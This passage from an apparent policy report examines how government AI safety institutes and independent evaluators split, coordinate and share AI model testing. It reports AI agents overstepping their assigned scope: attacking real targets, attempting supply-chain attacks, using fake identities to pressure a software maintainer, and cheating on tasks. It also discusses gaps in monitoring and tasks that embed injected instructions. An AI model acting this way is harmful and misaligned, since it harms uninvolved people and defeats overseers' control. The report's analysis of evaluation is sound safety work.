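Most of the new American laws set rules for evaluators but don't guarantee them any work. The table covers the main American measures, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, and the EU code of practice.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Risks covered | Guaranteed work on neglected risks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Sets up a state designation for IVOs | Safety and risk in general | No, evaluations are voluntary |
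| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | Not specified | No, it creates a register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need an outside audit every year from 2028 | Catastrophic | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large frontier developers need an assessment every six months | Catastrophic | No |
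| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators | Systemic risks | Only where a neglected risk is on the list |

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate evaluators that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. A school district could hire one to examine an AI tutor, but no developer or user of AI has to commission an evaluation. AB 1405 doesn't create demand either, though its register of auditors could help customers find one.

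Illinois does create demand for third-party audits. SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with one section of the law. That section requires a public framework explaining, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. On this wording, the auditor checks whether the company has met its duties and may not have to test a model. The law also requires auditors to be financially independent of frontier companies, which is awkward if the developer hires and pays them.

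The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Commerce Department license evaluators to verify that developers are reducing catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading developer releases a model about every two months on average. At that pace, a developer would release about three models between federal assessments and six between annual audits in Illinois.

The EU code covers access in more detail. It describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and for monitoring after release it requires access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. It also calls for "appropriate" access in general, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think these correspond roughly to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but accept that other readings are possible.

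They take the code's systemic risks to be weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Including manipulation could bring some money to a subject that gets less attention than the others, since a study of it might look at how a chatbot persuades people to keep talking. A study of loneliness or lost jobs would be much harder to fit into these categories. The developer also still chooses the evaluator, so the code gives a university no right to begin a study on its own.

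Two smaller American schemes leave more room for neglected risks. A bill in Ohio would let licensed evaluators choose which risks to assess, although no company would have to hire them. Connecticut's pilot programme gives companies a reason to pay for verification, because those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. That could create a market for checks on harms that lead to lawsuits, such as unfair hiring, but it would do less to encourage checks on mild or gradual harms.

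Evaluators would need more than money to get access under any of these laws. Kalkar and colleagues draw on the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers get data from large online platforms if they show that their request is necessary and proportionate. The platform can propose other data that would answer the question. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues would let an independent arbitrator make the final decision. If the evaluator still didn't receive the data, it could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the company couldn't pass by withholding data. A rule like this could let a licensed evaluator study companion chatbots without the company's consent, if lawmakers had included dependence among the risks to evaluate.

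## What it costs to coordinate the split

An evaluator with enough money and legal access to a company's data still needs to know what the government is already testing. This causes little trouble when a risk clearly belongs to one side. But some of the most important tests of 2026 fit both sides, or were run by the side that wouldn't have been assigned them under the split.

### Risks that belong to both sides

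In July 2026, a routine UK AISI test of hacking ability produced evidence about loss of control. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions outside their assigned scope, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

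The setup made this more likely. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task within the rules, though agents also broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed. The institute can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real. Still, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that UK AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

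UK AISI then looked for similar behaviour in simulations. On 28 September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on.

Government institutes and third-party evaluators are both well suited to this work. Building a realistic target may take classified knowledge, which favours the institutes, while METR and Apollo Research specialise in testing whether models do things nobody asked for. Misuse and unauthorised action are also hard to separate in practice. OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards against severe cyber harm had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model.

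Both kinds of evaluator would need the same records. If an agent leaves its assigned scope during a hacking test, its score may be meaningless, because it may have found the answer without doing the hard part. But for researchers studying loss of control, leaving the scope is the main result. In July, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for this behaviour, which it calls cheating, had attempted it. If an agency ran such a test in secret and released only the scores, METR and Apollo would miss some of the best evidence on loss of control, which they study. UK AISI intends to have METR review the July incident independently, which would be much harder to arrange for a classified test.

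UK AISI's work on persuasion raises a different problem, because a government institute is studying a risk that can be studied without a clearance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. Five of the eight authors are affiliated with UK AISI. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

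The AI systems changed opinions more than each group of humans did, by 8.2 points over ordinary people, 4.6 over elite debaters and 5.9 over professional canvassers. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had chosen to take online surveys, so other people might respond differently.

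Under the proposed split, this study would have gone to a third-party evaluator. But it would have been expensive for a small non-profit, since the researchers ran a tournament to find persuasive members of the public and paid canvassers £140 an hour. A strict split might therefore have prevented the study. A looser split would let the institute run it, but third-party evaluators would then need to know which unclassified subjects the institute planned to study.

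### Gaps, repeats and shared blind spots

Government institutes and third-party evaluators could each do their own work well and still leave a risk untested. Persuasion could easily be missed this way. A foundation might turn down a study of how chatbots influence voters because UK AISI already works on persuasion, just when a new minister tells the institute to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. Similarly, an agency testing hacking ability might leave unsanctioned behaviour to METR, while METR assumes that anyone running a hacking test would notice such behaviour.

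Secrecy makes duplicate testing harder to prevent, and the burden falls mostly on third-party evaluators. A cleared official can read METR's reports and avoid repeating its tests, but METR can't do the same with a classified test. The halt to CAISI's model reviews created a similar problem for work that wasn't necessarily classified.

Some repetition is worthwhile, though. Suppose two bodies each test for every problem, and each catches 60% of them. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss a problem is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so together they catch 84%. If they always catch the same problems, the second body adds nothing and the total stays at 60%. Now suppose each body instead specialises in half of the problems, and the extra practice lets it catch 80% of that half. Together they then catch 80% of all problems.

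Real evaluators probably fall between complete independence and complete overlap. Let r be the probability that the two generalists' results coincide on a given problem, and assume that they are otherwise independent. Together, the generalists catch a fraction 0.60r + 0.84(1 − r) = 0.84 − 0.24r of the problems, which is less than the specialists' 0.80 when r is greater than one sixth. Specialising can therefore catch more problems even when the two bodies share only some of their blind spots.

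But this assumes that the specialists' halves fit together perfectly. If some problems belong to neither specialist, the threshold rises quickly:

| Problems neither specialist covers | Problems the specialists catch | Specialising wins if r is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 76% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 72% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 60% | never |

The catch rates are invented, and nobody has measured r for real evaluators. But in the table, a 5% gap is enough to double the threshold, so a poorly coordinated split may be worse than having both sides test everything.

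The value of r could be fairly high. Anthropic reviewed four incidents from cybersecurity tests of its models and found that all four had occurred in evaluations built by the same partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. UK AISI's July test was a separate project with deliberate internet access, but it also lacked monitoring designed to catch bad behaviour as it happened. The institute says its configuration choices were common practice in the field, and evaluators who follow common practice are likely to repeat its mistakes.

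Specialising doesn't solve this, because nobody else is there to catch a lone specialist's mistakes. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, warns that avoiding all duplication in a new field could create a research "monoculture", and thinks several institutes should scrutinise some results and methods. For the most dangerous risks, that probably means paying for two tests even when one specialist is clearly better.

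### Requests to developers and time before release

Each extra evaluator also makes work for developers. Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator have to agree on access, security and what the evaluator may publish. If five developers each make a separate agreement with each of six evaluators, they need 5 × 6 = 30 agreements. If everyone goes through one broker, they need only 5 + 6 = 11. Adding a seventh evaluator takes five more agreements without the broker and one more with it.

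The broker reduces the work of negotiating but not the work of testing. The developer still has to give six evaluators access to the model, answer their questions and guard against each of them leaking its secrets. If the evaluators ask for different versions of the model or use different safety standards, the developer has more work. Thurnherr argues that when institutes agree on standards and methods, companies can spend more effort on safety measures and less on managing conflicting demands. She was writing about institutes in different countries, but the same should be true when some evaluators are private.

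Time before release is even harder to share. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when Anthropic was monitoring internal use. Some of the long tasks that concerned the company were hard to test in a short period.

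When time is short, evaluators also have more to gain from sharing what they see. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 43 runs. That is roughly how often the attempt on the public software project appeared in UK AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5. An evaluator with time for 10 runs has a 21% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Two evaluators who each do 10 runs have a 38% chance between them, but only if whoever sees it can tell the other. (The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which wasn't quite true in July because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.)

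Evaluators can test at the same time or take turns. Testing at the same time puts more pressure on the developer's staff and, if evaluators share a capped connection, leaves each with fewer attempts. Taking turns delays the release or gives the last evaluator very little time. The second evaluator could save days of work by building on the first one's prompts and tools, but it would also inherit any mistakes in them.

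### One model, different answers

Two competent evaluators can test the same model and get different results. The international network of government institutes has run joint exercises partly to find out why. By November 2026 it had published three, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

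The third exercise, described in full in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests on cybersecurity. The goal was to understand how to test agents, so the results and the models' abilities were secondary.

The datasets for Singapore's part contained 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. Singapore ran two models as agents and used two other models to judge whether the agents had behaved safely. Human annotators then assessed the same records and measured how often the judges disagreed with them.

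Part of the work was deciding what counted as a pass. In some tasks, the agent had to do something harmless, but a file it opened contained a malicious instruction. Seah and colleagues counted refusing the whole task as a failure, even though the agent had done no harm. Suppose an agent finishes 70 of 100 such tasks safely, refuses 20 and does something harmful in the other 10. It scores 70% under this rule, but 90% if refusals count as passes. Both rules are reasonable, since the first measures usefulness as well as safety and the second measures only safety.

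Some public datasets used a language model to imitate the tools that agents call, so an agent could get different replies each time. The institutes instead wrote the tools by hand to keep conditions the same across languages. In the cybersecurity part, the UK-led group separately analysed the effects of different prompts and of bugs in the test computers.

The amount of computing an evaluator allows a model to use can also change the result. In 2026, UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changed how capable agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how quickly the best models seemed to be improving. A government institute and a non-profit with different compute limits could therefore run identical tasks and still disagree about how capable a model is and how fast models are improving.

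Joint exercises can reveal these differences, but they take a lot of work and don't give every participant the same skills. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that the institutes leading the exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating results to designing tasks, and wrote 10 of the fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites it as a body that ran tests others had designed. A university that wrote questions for a government institute could likewise contribute usefully without being able to repeat the test on its own.

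The clearest recent disagreement is about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures from one comparison, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. But in UK AISI's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its scope more often than Sol.

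Both results could be correct, because the tests used different situations and Astra may behave well in one and badly in another. But someone who saw only OpenAI's comparison would conclude that the problem was almost solved. The disagreement is a strong argument for having more than one organisation test the same risk, and it was also useful because both results were public. Socket notes that OpenAI's own system card described outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks.

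Even when two evaluators' results agree, they may apply to different versions or uses of a system. Kalkar and colleagues recommend tying each finding to a particular version and use, and reviewing it when the developer updates the model. If an institute tests an early version and METR tests a later one, neither can safely rely on the other's result for the version it tested. To combine their work, they would need a record of exactly what each tested, including any safeguards switched off.

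### Findings that can't cross the classification barrier

After the July incident, UK AISI told GitHub, the platform the agents had used, and contacted other people affected. It also publicly explained what was wrong with its own test and recommended tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task has an allowed solution. Because this was public, any evaluator with a similar setup could fix its own setup before repeating the mistake.

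If the test had been classified, the institute could perhaps still have warned GitHub, but other evaluators might have kept running the same kind of test without knowing the danger. Besides missing the score, they would have had no reason to check their own equipment.

A classified result can also make public evidence misleading. Suppose OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol were public but UK AISI's simulations were secret. METR might reasonably decide that Astra's behaviour was a low priority and spend its time on another model. Officials who knew the secret results couldn't easily correct this, because even asking METR to look again at supply-chain attacks would hint at what UK AISI had found.

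### Cleared staff and contractors

One remedy is to get security clearances for a few people at third-party evaluators, who could then see what the government had tested and help find mistakes in classified methods. But Thurnherr and colleagues point out that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas. The federally funded research centres proposed as assessors of the NSA's benchmark would avoid some of this difficulty because they already have cleared staff.

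Having staff cleared for classified work would be a considerable burden for a small organisation. If Apollo had 20 employees and two moved to classified work, it would have a tenth fewer people for open research. Those two couldn't freely explain what they had learned to the other 18, and might have to avoid closely related open tests in case they accidentally revealed something. Clearances would let someone outside government check the work, but the public and most third-party evaluators would know no more than before.

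Governments can also hire contractors. In February 2025, Scale AI, a company that provides data and testing to AI developers, agreed to develop new evaluations with the US institute. Scale AI said developers of any size could choose to have it test their models once, then share the results with a network of government institutes if they wished. The tests might cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. This would spare the government from building all of its own testing facilities and developers from repeating the same test for each country.

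The division of labour has been described in two ways. In the 2025 announcement, the government creates benchmarks and independent organisations run the tests. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes the company building the benchmarks and running the tests, while the government provides expertise and interprets the results. Both versions divide evaluations by step instead of by risk, so the evaluation of a single risk can use both government knowledge and private engineering.

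Contracting also takes coordination, because officials have to define the work, check it and keep enough expertise to notice a bad test. Scale AI recommends contracting but is an interested party, and it works with leading AI developers as well as governments. If an institute and a non-profit both bought tests from the same contractor, r would be close to 1 and the second test would add little.

Under the 2025 arrangement, a developer decides whether to take the test and whether the institute sees the result, so officials may miss the models they have most reason to worry about. Neglected risks also need a government sponsor under this arrangement. Under the 2026 version, officials choose the highest-priority areas, which works well for national security but leaves an unpopular subject, such as dependence on chatbots, with no obvious sponsor.

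### A broker for access

A government institute could instead act as the broker in the earlier example. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could negotiate adequate access for third-party evaluators studying risks that would harm people outside the company. Evaluators could then depend less on contracts from the companies they test. The institute would also see who was studying what, so it could spot gaps and unnecessary duplication before testing began.

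The broker needs staff who can negotiate with both sides, and developers need to trust it with their secrets. Most institutes have no power to demand access, so they would be asking for favours on someone else's behalf. An institute that needs its own access to an unreleased model might not want to annoy the developer over a university's request for user records.

Replacing the 30 separate agreements with 11 through one broker also creates a single point of failure. If the broker lost its funding or political support, all six evaluators could lose access at once. CAISI's changes of leadership and priorities make this a realistic concern. Keeping a few direct agreements would reduce the risk but give up some of the savings.

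Kalkar and colleagues describe a discussion draft from June 2026 that would move CAISI closer to this role by making it the main body licensing private evaluators to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. But licensing evaluators isn't the same as negotiating access for them, and because the draft focuses on catastrophic risk, evaluators who study everyday harms would still have no broker.

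### What to share, and with whom

Thurnherr sorts information by whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak could help someone improve or misuse AI. She wrote the scheme for sharing between the British and American institutes and the international network, but it could also guide sharing with third-party evaluators:

| Class | Examples | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No brainers" | Research agendas, evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share |
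| "Gray area" | Detailed methods, early research, risk forecasts, test results after release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Don't share with the whole network, but perhaps with close allies |

The scheme shows that institutes can prevent some gaps without revealing any results. If an institute shares its research agenda, a foundation can see that nobody plans to study AI companions and decide to pay for the work. Sorting and sharing information takes staff time, and Thurnherr warns that an institute may find it harder to change a strategy after telling others about it.

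The biggest remaining gap is just before release, when another evaluator's results would be most useful. Those results are in the most restricted class because a leak could help competitors and damage the developer's trust in the institute. Some plans may also be more sensitive than the table suggests, since even a project's title could reveal a weakness.

A government institute could share its results in three tiers. The public would get a short statement of what the institute tested, the developer and approved third-party evaluators would get the unclassified results and methods, and only cleared staff would see the rest. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest something similar for developers, which could publish a redacted report on their evaluations and give public bodies a fuller one.

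Even a short public statement could prevent mistakes if it described the limits of the testing. Kalkar and colleagues want verification records to include the version tested, anything excluded from the review, and how those exclusions limit the conclusion. For example, an institute could say it had tested a model's hacking ability but hadn't checked whether the model stayed within its assigned scope. METR would then know this question was still open, without learning anything about the classified tasks.

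Someone has to write each version of the report and check that it doesn't reveal too much, which could take up valuable time before a release. Officials might put reassuring findings in the public version and embarrassing ones in a restricted version, and readers without access to both couldn't tell. An independent reviewer with a clearance could compare the versions, but would need permission to say publicly when the public one was misleading.
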